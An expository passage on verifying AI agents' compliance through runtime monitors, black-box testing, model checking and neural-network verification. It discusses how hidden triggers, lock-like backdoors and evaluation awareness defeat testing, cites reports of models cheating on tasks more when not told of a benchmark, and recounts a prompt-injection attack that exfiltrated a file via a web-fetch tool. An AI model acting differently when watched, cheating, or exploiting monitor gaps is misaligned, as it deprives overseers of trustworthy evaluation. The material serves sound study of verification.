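"Every order is eventually delivered", or □(order → ◇deliver) with numbered orders, is a liveness property. No finite trace can refute it. If a shop has taken 500 orders in ten years and delivered nothing, it could still deliver all 500 and take no more orders, which would make the rule true of the whole run. No finite trace can confirm the rule either, because the shop could take another order and never deliver it. The monitor therefore returns "undecided" after every event. Bauer and colleagues call a trace "ugly" if no continuation can lead to a final verdict, and for this rule even the empty trace is ugly.

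A three-day deadline, □(order → ◇≤3 deliver), makes the delivery rule a safety property, as a deadline did for the auction's payment rule. The monitor now needs a clock as well as a list of events, because the violation is three days passing without a delivery. A parcel that arrives on the fifth day satisfies the original rule but breaks the new one, so the market has to choose the number of days and announce it in advance.

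Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the strong until formula (¬pay) U approve combines the safety property that no payment precedes approval with the liveness property that approval eventually comes. A finite trace can show a violation of only the safety property.

Bauer and colleagues call a property monitorable if every finite trace has at least one continuation that leads to a final verdict. This includes all safety properties, properties like "order 17 is eventually delivered", which a trace can confirm but not refute, and some others. One of their formulas, adapted to an agent, requires it to search or draft until it receives approval, or else to search forever. The monitor reports compliance if approval arrives, and a violation if the agent does anything other than search or draft before then.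 An agent that searches forever complies and one that drafts forever does not, but the monitor returns "undecided" throughout both runs. Monitorability therefore means only that a verdict always remains possible. Amjad and colleagues arrange this and several other notions of monitorability in a hierarchy. For systems that behave randomly, *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes a monitor that gives a verdict with a numerical confidence, even on liveness properties.

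### Halting an agent before it breaks a rule

A monitor placed between an agent and its tools can block an action as well as report it. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism has to judge each run on its own, because it sees no others. It cannot allow a violation that a later step might repair, because the program might stop first. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Only safety properties meet these conditions, so halting cannot enforce any other kind of rule.

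A monitor can easily enforce "no payment before approval" by blocking the payment. Another of Schneider's examples is a rule that once a customer has paid, the service provider may do nothing except serve that customer. The monitor halts a provider who tries to do something else first, but a provider who does nothing never triggers it, and the customer gets no service.

Halting an agent also fails to enforce some safety properties. A monitor can detect that the shop has missed its three-day deadline, but halting the shop will neither deliver the parcel nor stop time. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead, halting does enforce it, since a halted program takes no more steps, but whoever was waiting still does not get the resource.

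Schneider also describes a two-state monitor that forbids a program to send anything once it has read a file. This would have stopped the attack in which a web page induced an agent to read a private file and send out its contents. The monitor would also block many harmless messages, because it forbids all sending after a file is read, not only leaks. And it works only if its author identifies every way of sending data. In that attack the data left through a tool for fetching web pages, so a monitor that covered only e-mail would have missed it. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, envisages similar monitors for language models that treat the model as opaque and check its outputs.

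### The fish market

All these monitors see every event the rule mentions. In an open market, each participant sees only part of what happens, and *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* examines what follows from this in a fish auction. An auctioneer, A, calls a price for a bucket of fish. Each bidder answers yes or no, and silence counts as no. If exactly one bidder says yes, that bidder gets the fish. A lowers the price if nobody says yes and raises it if several do.

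A's call commits it to deliver the fish if exactly one bidder accepts, and a bidder who accepts commits to pay on delivery. If two bidders accept, A is free of its commitment. If the fish are spoiled, the bidder doesn't have to pay.

The agents have no common clock, so they use vector clocks to put messages in order. Each agent keeps one counter for every agent in the market. It adds one to its own counter whenever it sends or receives a message, and attaches all its counters to each message it sends. When it receives a message, it also raises any of its counters that are lower than those in the message. One run with two bidders, B1 and B2, goes as follows:

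| Message | From and to | Content | Timestamp [A, B1, B2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | A to B1 | 50 | [1, 0, 0] |
| m2 | A to B2 | 50 | [2, 0, 0] |
| m3 | B1 to A | No | [1, 2, 0] |
| m4 | B2 to A | No | [2, 0, 2] |
| m5 | A to B1 | 40 | [5, 2, 2] |
| m6 | A to B2 | 40 | [6, 2, 2] |
| m7 | B1 to A | Yes | [5, 4, 2] |

A then hands over the fish and B1 pays.

One timestamp is earlier than another if none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. So m3 precedes m5, but neither m3 nor m4 precedes the other, so neither bidder's answer can have influenced the other's. A's record contains all seven messages, while B1's contains only m1, m3, m5 and m7. B1 can tell from the timestamp on m5 that B2 had taken two steps by then, but not what B2 answered.

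Suppose B1 backs out after m7. A can establish this from its own record, which contains B1's yes and would also contain any message that ended B1's commitment. If B1 explicitly refuses to pay, it is in breach immediately. If B1 stays silent, the problem is again that "eventually" has no deadline, so the market has to set one or declare the auction over.

Suppose that B1 keeps its word, but A delivers nothing after m7 and calls 50 again. A was right to raise the price if B2 also said yes at 40, but is cheating if B2 declined. B1 cannot tell which happened, because its record is the same in both cases. If B2 contributes its record and it contains no yes, the two records together show exactly one acceptance, so A is in breach. In a real fish market, any bystander could work this out because everyone shouts.

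Venkatraman and Singh prove that this holds generally. A creditor sees both the message that creates a commitment to it and the message that resolves it, because the protocol specifies who must be notified. For example, a debtor who delegates a commitment must notify both the creditor and the new debtor. A commitment's creation also always precedes its final resolution in the vector-clock order, so a verifier can check the partially ordered record directly. It doesn't have to try every possible order of the messages, and the number of possible orders can grow exponentially. Finally, checking one agent's record, or a group's pooled records, gives the same result as checking the complete record if that agent or group sees every commitment the rule mentions.

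The proofs assume that the network delivers every message and that agents are not malicious and do not forge timestamps. These assumptions are a weakness in a method for catching cheats. If B1's payment message is lost, B1 looks like a defaulter even if it is honest. If B2 said yes and now hides it, the auctioneer, A, looks guilty in the pooled records even if it is honest. Venkatraman and Singh leave faked and denied messages to future research, though they mention that a market authority could ask for certified logs. If bidders had to sign their messages, A could defend itself by producing B2's signed yes.

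In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) gives a general account of what an observer can know from a partial view of a run. The observer knows that something has happened if it happened in every possible run that would have looked the same to that observer. Wooldridge used a similar definition for what a program knows, but Bollig applies it to the verifier. In one of Bollig's examples, an error is invisible but always produces a visible signal two steps later, so an observer familiar with the system can infer the error from the signal. In a variant, the signal always comes but may take arbitrarily long. In another system, runs with and without the error look identical, so watching can't show whether the error occurred.

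### From single runs to the whole program

A single breach proves that a program does not always comply, but clean runs, like the bidder's hundred paid lots, do not prove that it does. Venkatraman and Singh conclude that observation can falsify the correctness of an agent's construction but cannot verify it. How much confidence to place in a long series of clean runs is a statistical question. Even a proven breach may not be the program's fault, since the trace will also lack a payment if the bidder ordered a transfer and the bank lost it.

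Some properties, called hyperproperties, concern sets of runs rather than single runs. Suppose an agent negotiates under a secret limit of 500 euros and offers 400. This run alone cannot show whether the offer depends on the limit. If a tester repeats the negotiation with a limit of 700 and gets an offer of 550, the offer does depend on the limit, provided that everything else was the same and the agent is deterministic. "The reply does not depend on the secret" requires that any two runs with the same incoming messages contain the same replies. Two runs can refute it, but no finite number can confirm it. Halting the agent cannot enforce it exactly either, and Schneider had already excluded rules about information flow for this reason.

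An agent that chooses its words partly at random would fail this test even if it never looked at the secret. A fairer rule is that for every run there is another possible run with the same messages and replies but a different secret, so nobody can be sure of the secret from the messages alone. In symbols, this is ∀π ∃π′ □F, where π and π′ are runs and □F means that at every moment their visible events are equal and their secrets differ. Watching can no longer show even that an agent breaks the rule, because the matching run may be one the agent has not produced yet.

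*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about all rules of this form. A black-box monitor can never reach a verdict if, under F, some state does not match itself and every state has some conceivable match. If either condition fails, the rule is monitorable. The rule about secrets meets both conditions, since a secret never differs from itself and a different one is always conceivable. To see why the theorem holds, suppose the monitor has observed some finite set of runs. The system might go on to produce every conceivable run, in which case each run has a match. Or the observed runs might all continue with the same state, one that does not match itself, and the system might produce no others, in which case no run has a match. The monitor cannot rule out either possibility, so it cannot reach a verdict.

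The argument depends on the assumption that the system might do anything, but a verifier with some knowledge of the program can rule out some behaviours. Stucki and colleagues call a monitor grey-box if it uses an approximate description of the runs the program can produce, and white-box if the description is exact. Such knowledge also helps with ordinary properties. Bollig describes a system that at some point produces either a certain signal or an error, and after that produces neither. Once the signal appears, an observer who knows how the system works can confirm that an error will never occur. Without that knowledge, no finite trace is enough to confirm it.

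Stucki and colleagues applied the idea to data minimisation, the principle in European data protection law that a program should collect only the data it needs. When the data come from separate sources, their formal version requires that for any two different values of an input, some setting of the other inputs makes the results differ. Otherwise the program doesn't need to know which of the two values the input has. Compliance with this rule also depends on whether certain runs exist, and when the possible inputs are infinite, no black-box monitor can decide whether a program complies.

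One of their test programs computes a road toll from the hours at which a car passes three stations and the number of passengers. In the first recorded trip, the car passes the first station at hour 20 and the fee is 770. In the second, it passes at hour 2 and the fee is 616, but the other details also differ, so an outsider cannot tell whether the change from 20 to 2 ever affects the fee. The team's tool, minion, derives a logical description of the fee from the program's Java code and uses an automatic solver to check whether the two hours could ever give different fees with all other inputs equal. They cannot, because both fall under the night rate. Minion therefore reports a violation after the second trip, because the first station should have passed on "night" and not the exact hour.

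The team tried minion on four Java methods with sets of 100 traces each. On random inputs, it reported a violation in about half a second, after 2 to 31 seconds of analysing the code. When the inputs had been reduced to what each source needed to send, it always returned "undecided". It could hardly have done better, because the team also proved that if a program has infinitely many possible inputs, even a monitor with full knowledge of the program cannot confirm from a finite set of runs that it complies.

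Nor does minion find every violation. No algorithm can decide the rule for all programs, so the solver sometimes stops without an answer. Loops are especially difficult. The tool either follows a loop for a fixed number of rounds, and may then miss violations, or relies on a programmer to supply a statement that stays true in every round. Both methods need the source code, which the toll operator has but a motorist does not.

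## What finite testing of a closed agent can settle

A motorist cannot read the toll program, but can drive past the first station once at hour 20 and once at hour 2, keeping everything else the same, and compare the fees. A monitor cannot make this comparison because it cannot choose which events occur. A tester with black-box access can choose them, but has time for only a limited number of runs.

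### The combination lock

A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible combinations, and an n-digit lock has 10ⁿ. Someone with only the keypad may have to try them all, but someone who can read the lock's program finds the combination there at once.

*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) uses combination locks to prove a limit on all black-box testing. Each lock is a chain of states. In each state, one input leads to the next state and every other input leads back to the start. A four-digit lock has five states, with the fault in the last. Suppose a tester has pressed fewer than 10,000 keys and seen no fault. Each key press completes at most one new four-digit sequence, so at least one sequence has never occurred. A lock with that combination would have produced the same outputs as a machine with no fault, so the tester cannot tell them apart. In general, if a machine accepts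 p different inputs and may have n states, ruling out a fault can take on the order of pⁿ⁻¹ steps.

An agent could contain a lock like this by accident or by design. A bidding agent might pay for every lot unless it receives four specific messages in a specific order. Anyone who knows the sequence can demonstrate the fault by sending those four messages, so an insider who leaked it could save outsiders the search.

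### Learning a model of the agent

Peled and colleagues also describe a method, black-box checking, that can prove a property from outside. It assumes that the agent is deterministic, that the tester can reset it and knows all its possible inputs, and that it has at most n states. The tester then repeats three steps:

1. **Learn.** Send the agent sequences of inputs and build a small state machine that gives the same answers. Dana Angluin's learning algorithm chooses the sequences.
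2. **Check.** Use model checking to search this machine for a violation of the property. If there is one, try the same inputs on the real agent. If the agent also breaks the property, the fault is real and the tester stops. Otherwise the machine was wrong, and the tester returns to step 1 with the inputs that exposed the difference.
3. **Test.** If the machine satisfies the property, compare it with the agent systematically, first on the assumption that the agent has no more states than the machine, then one more, and so on up to n. Any difference leads back to step 1. If there is still none at n, the agent satisfies the property.

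The result covers every possible run, like a Type 1 proof, as long as the assumptions are true. Because the number of states is bounded, a finite test can even refute a liveness property. Suppose a shop's agent has at most 50 states and answers "soon" each time a customer asks about an order. After 51 identical exchanges, it must have repeated a state. Since it is deterministic, it will keep answering "soon" for as long as the customer keeps asking, and the order will never arrive.

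The bound is also what makes the method expensive. The tests in step 3 come from Vasilevskii and Chow, and their cost grows as l² · n · pⁿ⁻ˡ⁺¹, where l is the number of states in the learned machine. For an agent with ten possible inputs and a learned machine of five states, the formula gives the following, up to a constant factor:

| States the agent may have | Inputs needed | Time at 1,000 inputs a second |
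|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,250 | About a second |
| 6 | 15,000 | 15 seconds |
| 7 | 175,000 | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 250 million | 3 days |
| 15 | 37.5 trillion | 1,200 years |

Each extra state multiplies the work by a little more than ten, because any known state could be the start of a lock that is one digit longer.

Testing cannot establish a bound on the agent's number of states, because a system may behave properly for an unknown number of rounds and then fail, which Peleska (2008) calls the time-bomb problem. Peleska therefore counts a known maximum number of states as grey-box knowledge, which seems right, since somebody who has seen the design has to vouch for it. A tester without a bound can still run the procedure until time runs out, and any violation of a safety property found that way is real. If the tester finds none, either the agent is correct or both the agent and its smallest fault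 exceed a certain size.

Locks are a worst case. Peled and colleagues show that for almost all machines with randomly drawn transitions, a test whose length grows only polynomially with the number of states will find a fault. Proving that there is no fault still requires a test whose length grows exponentially with the number of extra states. But real agents are not drawn at random, and someone who wanted to hide a backdoor would build something like a lock.

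Language-model agents are far outside the range of this method. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word inputs. The agent may also choose its words partly at random and keep memories that an outsider cannot reset. A tester can still estimate how often such an agent fails.

### Counting clean runs

If an agent fails in a fraction q of its runs, the probability that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. This probability equals 0.05 when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, meaning that an agent with a higher failure rate would produce n clean runs less than 5% of the time. The calculation does not assume that the agent is deterministic or that its number of states is bounded.

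After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If customers use the agent a million times a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. This may be acceptable for misspelt names but hardly for payments to the wrong account. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean runs.

All this assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, and that the agent in use is the one that was tested, which customers of a closed vendor agent cannot take for granted. Suppose that, for the bidder whose code defaults on anything above 1,000 euros, only one test auction in 10,000 goes that high, but one real auction in ten does. The probability that 3,000 tests include no auction above 1,000 euros is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. If that happens, the tester would report at most 1,000 defaults per million auctions, when the true number is 100,000.

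Better analysis of the same results would not help. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers agents whose behaviour depends on a hidden trigger that is rare in tests and common in use. If each of m tests sets off the trigger with probability ε, the worst-case expected error of any estimate has a floor proportional to (1 − ε)ᵐ. The result matters for triggers that nobody has thought of, since a tester who suspects that price matters can test the agent on expensive lots.

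A low failure rate also does not protect against someone who chooses the inputs. If 3,000 random combinations fail to open a lock, another random guess will probably fail too, but a thief who knows the combination will open it every time.

### Agents that respond to being tested

The trigger may also be the test itself. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identifiability, the statistical question of whether the data could ever single out one explanation. Three definitions set it up:

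- An **evaluation regime** E is a finite test procedure. It determines which interactions the tester can observe.
- An agent shows **evaluation awareness** if its actions depend on a signal z that carries any information about whether E is under way. The signal might be a phrase in the system prompt or an implausibly tidy set of files. The agent need not have any concept of a test, and the dependence may be an accident of training.
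- A hypothesis θ describes how the agent would act in every possible interaction. The **indistinguishability set** contains all the hypotheses that predict exactly the same results under E as the true one.

The theorem assumes that the tester observes only finitely many interactions, that agents may act on z, and that two hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree on everything that happens under E but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test within E can tell θ from θ′.

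The proof writes out the probability of an observed history h, in which the tester sends inputs o₁, o₂ and so on, and the agent responds with actions a₁, a₂ and so on:

P(h) = Σ_z P(z | E) · Πᵢ P(oᵢ | earlier steps) · π(aᵢ | earlier steps, oᵢ, z)

The first two factors describe the test. Only π, the agent's rule for choosing actions, depends on the hypothesis, and under E it is the same for θ and θ′. Each history therefore has the same probability under θ as under θ′, and so does any score computed from the histories. Repeating the test cannot distinguish the two hypotheses.

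The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. If two hypotheses agree on every test, no test can separate them, as the lock with the untried combination shows without any evaluation awareness. With evaluation awareness, the tests can miss the fault even if they contain exactly the tasks that occur in use, because the agent responds to some other difference between testing and use.

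Santos-Grueiro simulated a simple case where an agent must cross a grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge in the test layouts, but in use they appear only half the time. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

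The theorem applies only if its assumptions hold, as Santos-Grueiro stresses, and the third may be false of a particular agent. Training might favour simple agents with no separate behaviour for tests. In response to this objection, Santos-Grueiro fine-tunes a small language model to switch its behaviour when its instructions announce an evaluation. This proves that such agents can exist, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training produces them.

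The theorem is also about identifying a single hypothesis, which is more than most verifiers need to do. An auctioneer doesn't need to know which of two hypotheses is true if the bidder pays under both. Tests can still find faults, because one default in a test rules out every hypothesis under which the bidder always pays, whether or not the agent responds to tests.

Testers can also shrink the indistinguishability set by making tests resemble use. Santos-Grueiro proves a bound for this:

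V ≤ √(2 · I)

V is the largest difference between the probability of any set of actions in tests and its probability in use. I is the information, in natural units, that the agent's observations carry about whether it is being tested or used, assuming that the two are equally likely beforehand. If I is zero, the agent's behaviour cannot differ between tests and use. If I is 0.005, which is under 1% of the information needed to identify a test with certainty, V is at most 0.1. That is a weak guarantee against rare disasters, since an act that never happens in tests could happen in one use out of ten. Lowering the limit on V to one in a thousand would require I to be 0.0000005.

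### How often current models recognise tests

Current models receive far more information than that. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve language models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They measured the probability that a random test transcript gets a more test-like score than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each closed vendor's family scored highest. All twelve date from early 2026 or before, so today's models may well do better.

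Li and colleagues regard these figures as an upper bound on what the models would notice without being asked, if the models answer honestly. The figures also depend partly on writing style. In a separate comparison of transcripts from real use, which model wrote them explained 11% of the variation in scores, and all the judges found Claude's transcripts the most like real use.

Unprompted remarks about being tested are less common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found them extremely rare in its test environments, but treats this as a lower bound because a model may not write down everything that influences it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects figures published by Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. When Anthropic looked at internal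 representations, it found signs of test recognition in 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the report gives almost no indication of how large the effect on behaviour was, or even whether it made the model look better or worse. An outside tester could not have obtained the 43% figure, because it comes from the model's internals.

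The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. According to a short review in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one group changed the rate of covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

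Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of the gap people usually fear. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made a large difference, and the correct purpose shifted success rates in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. So an agent may fail a safety test because it has misread what the test is about.

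Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in use. Its sign determines what a tester can conclude. Suppose an agent acts covertly in 5% of tests, and the vendor promises at most 10% in use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the promise is false even though the test appeared to support it. If the differential is positive, the rate in tests is a safe upper limit on the rate in use. In either case, the tester has established that the agent can act covertly.

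Averaging an agent's results from tests and real use does not show how the two differ. If both count equally, an agent that passes every test and fails in every real use has the same average as one that passes half the time in both. The tester has to measure the two separately, which Hsu and Arnesen could do because they had production data, but an outsider usually has only the tests.

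## What access to code and state can settle

A verifier who has an agent's program can examine runs that no tester has tried, such as the one that opens the combination lock. This helps most when the code explicitly labels the agent's beliefs and plans.

### Programs with explicit beliefs and plans

Gwendolen is a language for agents of this kind. A Gwendolen agent has a list of beliefs, a list of goals and a set of plans. Each plan has a trigger (usually a new goal or belief), a guard (what the agent must believe for the plan to apply) and a body (the steps to take). FIPA's standard did not define exactly what "the agent believes p" means, but in Gwendolen it means that p is on the belief list or follows from it by rules in the program.

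Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, describe AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a model checker for Gwendolen and similar languages. The interpreter that executes the agent is a Java program, and AJPF runs it on a special Java virtual machine that can save its state and return to it later. Whenever a run could continue in several ways, AJPF does the following:

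1. Save the current state.
2. Follow one continuation until it ends or reaches a state that the search has already covered.
3. Go back to the saved state and follow the next continuation, until none is left.

The search ends because the number of states is assumed to be finite. This assumption also lets the search settle liveness properties, as in black-box checking. For example, "eventually p" is false if the search finds a loop in which p never comes true.

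The agent's sensor reports depend on the outside world, which nobody can model completely. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) have the checker, AJPF, supply the reports instead. Each time the agent requests its perceptions, AJPF branches and tries every combination on a list the verifiers drew up.

They also change the property from □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", to □B¬bad, where B stands for the agent's beliefs. They read the new formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Strictly, the formula is stronger than this reading, because an agent with no opinion on the matter satisfies the reading but not the formula. Either way, the verifier judges the agent's choices by the information the agent had.

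### The rescue robot

Their simplest example is a robot that searches a collapsed building for a buried person. The building is a grid of nine squares, and the robot may leave once it has found the person or believes that the area is empty. One of its plans, put into words, is:

```
trigger:  the goal of leaving the area
guard:    believes it is at square S, sees nobody there,
          and believes that square T is unchecked
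body:     record S as empty; record its position as T; move to T
```

At every request, the checker lets the sensor report either a person or nobody. AJPF proved two properties under these conditions:

- □(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty)): whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty.
- □¬B human → (◇B at(0,0) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2)): if the robot never believes that it sees a person, it eventually believes of each of the nine squares that it is there.

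Both properties concern only the robot's beliefs. The plan records the new position before the motors move, so a robot with a jammed wheel could stand still, come to believe it had visited all nine squares, and satisfy the second property.

To prove that the robot finds the person, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square (the sensor assumption), it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there (the motor assumption), and the person does not move. Suppose the robot never believes it sees the person. By the second property, it will at some point believe it is in the person's square. By the motor assumption, it is there, and by the sensor assumption, it then believes it sees the person, which is a contradiction. So at some point the robot believes it sees the person, and by the sensor assumption, the two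 are then in the same square.

The proof fails without the third assumption, because the person could crawl into a square that the robot has already checked. Dennis and colleagues see an advantage in stating such assumptions in the theorem, where a user can read them, rather than deep inside a simulation. But no real sensor is always right, so they hope to move to probabilistic theorems, such as one that assumes sensors are correct 98% of the time.

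A second robot lifts rubble when the searcher reports a person. The team checked each robot separately and used logic to combine the results, assuming that every message arrives. One version of the lifter keeps lifting until its sensors report that the person is clear. Nobody can prove that it will ever believe the person is free, because the sensors might never report it. But the team could prove that once the lifter believes it knows where the person is, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free.

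### Satellites, and the growth of the search

The same paper applies the method to software written for satellites that fly in formation. The checks took the following time on a 2.8 GHz laptop:

| Property, given assumptions about planning and communication | What could go wrong in the check | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | No thruster faults | 33 | 10 seconds |
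| The same | Faults in one thruster, all repairable | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, or believes it has a broken thruster | Faults in any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| The leader of four satellites, once it believes they form a square, eventually believes they form a line | No thruster faults | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

The programmers had already tested this code in simulation and on a hardware test bed. AJPF still found situations that the code did not handle properly, such as another fault report from a repaired thruster, or one that arrives after the satellite has aborted the manoeuvre. The team added plans for these situations.

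The number of states grows quickly because each additional yes-or-no report doubles the combinations the checker has to try at every step. Conditions in the property also add to the search. When the team tried to state the repair conditions for all three thrusters, the automaton became too large to build in reasonable time, so the result in the second row covers only one thruster. They also let reports change only when the satellite acts, so the proof does not cover a fault that comes and goes while the agent is deliberating.

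### Sincerity as a property of code

If an agent's code represents its beliefs explicitly, a verifier can check a sincerity condition like FIPA's. Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues did this in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (2006) using MABLE, a C-like language that gives each agent beliefs, desires and intentions. A compiler translates MABLE programs for the model checker SPIN. A separate file defines what each type of message requires of the sender and does to the receiver, so the same program can run under different message semantics.

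In one test program, agent 1 starts with the beliefs a = 10, b = 2 and c = 5, picks one at random and sends it to agent 2 as an "inform" message. The model checker SPIN confirmed the property that whenever agent 1 sends "a = 10", it believes that a = 10. The researchers then deleted the line that gives agent 1 its belief about a and set the semantics to send messages without checking the sender's beliefs, and the property failed. Under a sincere semantics, agent 1 would have waited to send the message until it believed that a = 10, even if that never happened.

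They also varied the receiver. A credulous receiver adopts whatever it is told, and they confirmed with SPIN that it always comes to believe the message. A sceptical receiver comes to believe only that the sender wants to be believed, and whether it also believes the message depends on the rest of its program.

A dishonest programmer could probably pass the sincerity check by adding the false statement to the agent's beliefs just before sending it, while the rest of the program acts on the true value. The checker tests what is on the list called "beliefs", regardless of how the program uses that list. Wooldridge's earlier rule, which requires knowledge, would catch this.

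The larger example is a 250-line program in which a manager advertises a task to two bidders and awards it to one. Checking each property took about six minutes on a 500 MHz computer. But a verifier with access to the code can still check the wrong formula. One formula is supposed to mean that a bidder eventually performs the task at a different reward from the one advertised, but it only requires the advertised reward, 5, to be smaller than a variable that the manager's code sets to 65,535 before it compares any bids. As printed, the formula comes true in every run, even when a bidder accepts the advertised reward.

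### Why no checker works for every program

Rice's theorem (1953) limits all such tools. It states that no program can decide, for every input program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) applies the theorem to agents, representing a standard of conduct as a set of good histories of inputs and actions. If some histories are bad and a good action is always available, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent always keeps to the standard.

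No checker can determine for every agent whether it will ever break a spending limit. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given agent ever pays more than 500 euros. For any program X that makes no payments, we could write an agent that runs X and then pays 600 euros. This agent breaks the limit if and only if X stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

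The theorem rules out only a checker that takes any program as input, always answers and is always right. Proofs about particular programs are still possible. Jilk gives the example of an agent that never does anything, which clearly breaks no rule against bad actions. AJPF handles agents with finitely many states, so an exhaustive search will give an answer if there is enough time. Other tools take any program but sometimes return no answer, as minion did with the toll program.

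Jilk is more worried about the labour of proof, because every change to the code needs a new proof and an agent that learns needs a proof covering everything it might learn. Jilk describes an alternative, a monitor that blocks any action the rules forbid. A verifier can prove the monitor correct once, and the proof still holds if the agent changes, as long as the meaning of the agent's inputs and actions stays the same.

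Jilk also argues that layered approaches, which verify the decision-making part of a system alone, confuse intentions with outcomes and so guarantee nothing. The robot with the jammed wheel shows how much intentions and outcomes can differ. But Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their AJPF proofs concern decisions, and their theorem about finding the person guarantees an outcome, given assumptions that an engineer can test.

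The code that runs can also differ from the code examined. AJPF checks the agent's actual source code, which *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) counts as a benefit over checking a separate model. But Gwendolen runs as bytecode on a Java virtual machine, and the proof does not cover errors in that machine or the hardware. The difference is greater for MABLE, which exists mainly for model checking. Wooldridge and colleagues suggested generating Java from verified MABLE programs, and admitted that one could then claim compliance "plausibly (if not entirely accurately)". The verifier also needs evidence, such as attestation, that the program in use is the one examined.

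### Weights are code without labels

A language model's weights are code in the sense that, together with a short program for the arithmetic, they determine what the model computes from any input. But programmers wrote only the arithmetic and the training procedure, while training produced the billions of numbers in the weights, none of which is labelled "at(2,2)" or "plan to pay". A verifier cannot check □B¬bad on a language model because nobody knows which numbers B refers to.

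Even without labels, a neural-network verifier can check relations between a network's numerical inputs and outputs. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. For example, the input condition may be that no pixel differs from a given image by more than ε, and the output condition may be that the network still recognises the same digit. In real arithmetic, infinitely many images meet that input condition, so testing cannot cover them all. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

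A network with two neurons can illustrate the usual method. Its input x lies between −1 and 1. One neuron computes a = max(0, x), the other computes b = max(0, −x), and the network outputs a + b. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

1. **Bound.** Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This does not prove the property.
2. **Branch.** Split the problem according to whether x is negative. If it is not, b is 0 and the output is at most 1. If it is, a is 0 and the output is again at most 1.

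The property is true in both halves, so the verifier has proved it. With n such neurons, a search may have to check up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations. The better tools compute tight bounds that make most of the splits unnecessary.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked thirteen tools and placed α,β-CROWN, from a team led from the University of Illinois, first. A correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and a timeout scored zero. The time limits for all the problems in one benchmark could total at most six hours. The benchmarks include the ACAS Xu networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, which have 300 neurons each, and VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights. The tools do not necessarily solve every problem on these networks, and even VGG-16 is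 small compared with language models, which can have trillions of weights.

The network's size is probably a smaller obstacle than specifying the property to verify. Nobody can write a numerical condition that picks out every input that amounts to a win notice, or every output that is honest. But verifiers can now state some properties that compare runs. VNN-LIB 2.0, a format released this year, was designed to cover conditions on several applications of the same network. A verifier would need such a condition to show that an offer does not depend on a secret price limit.

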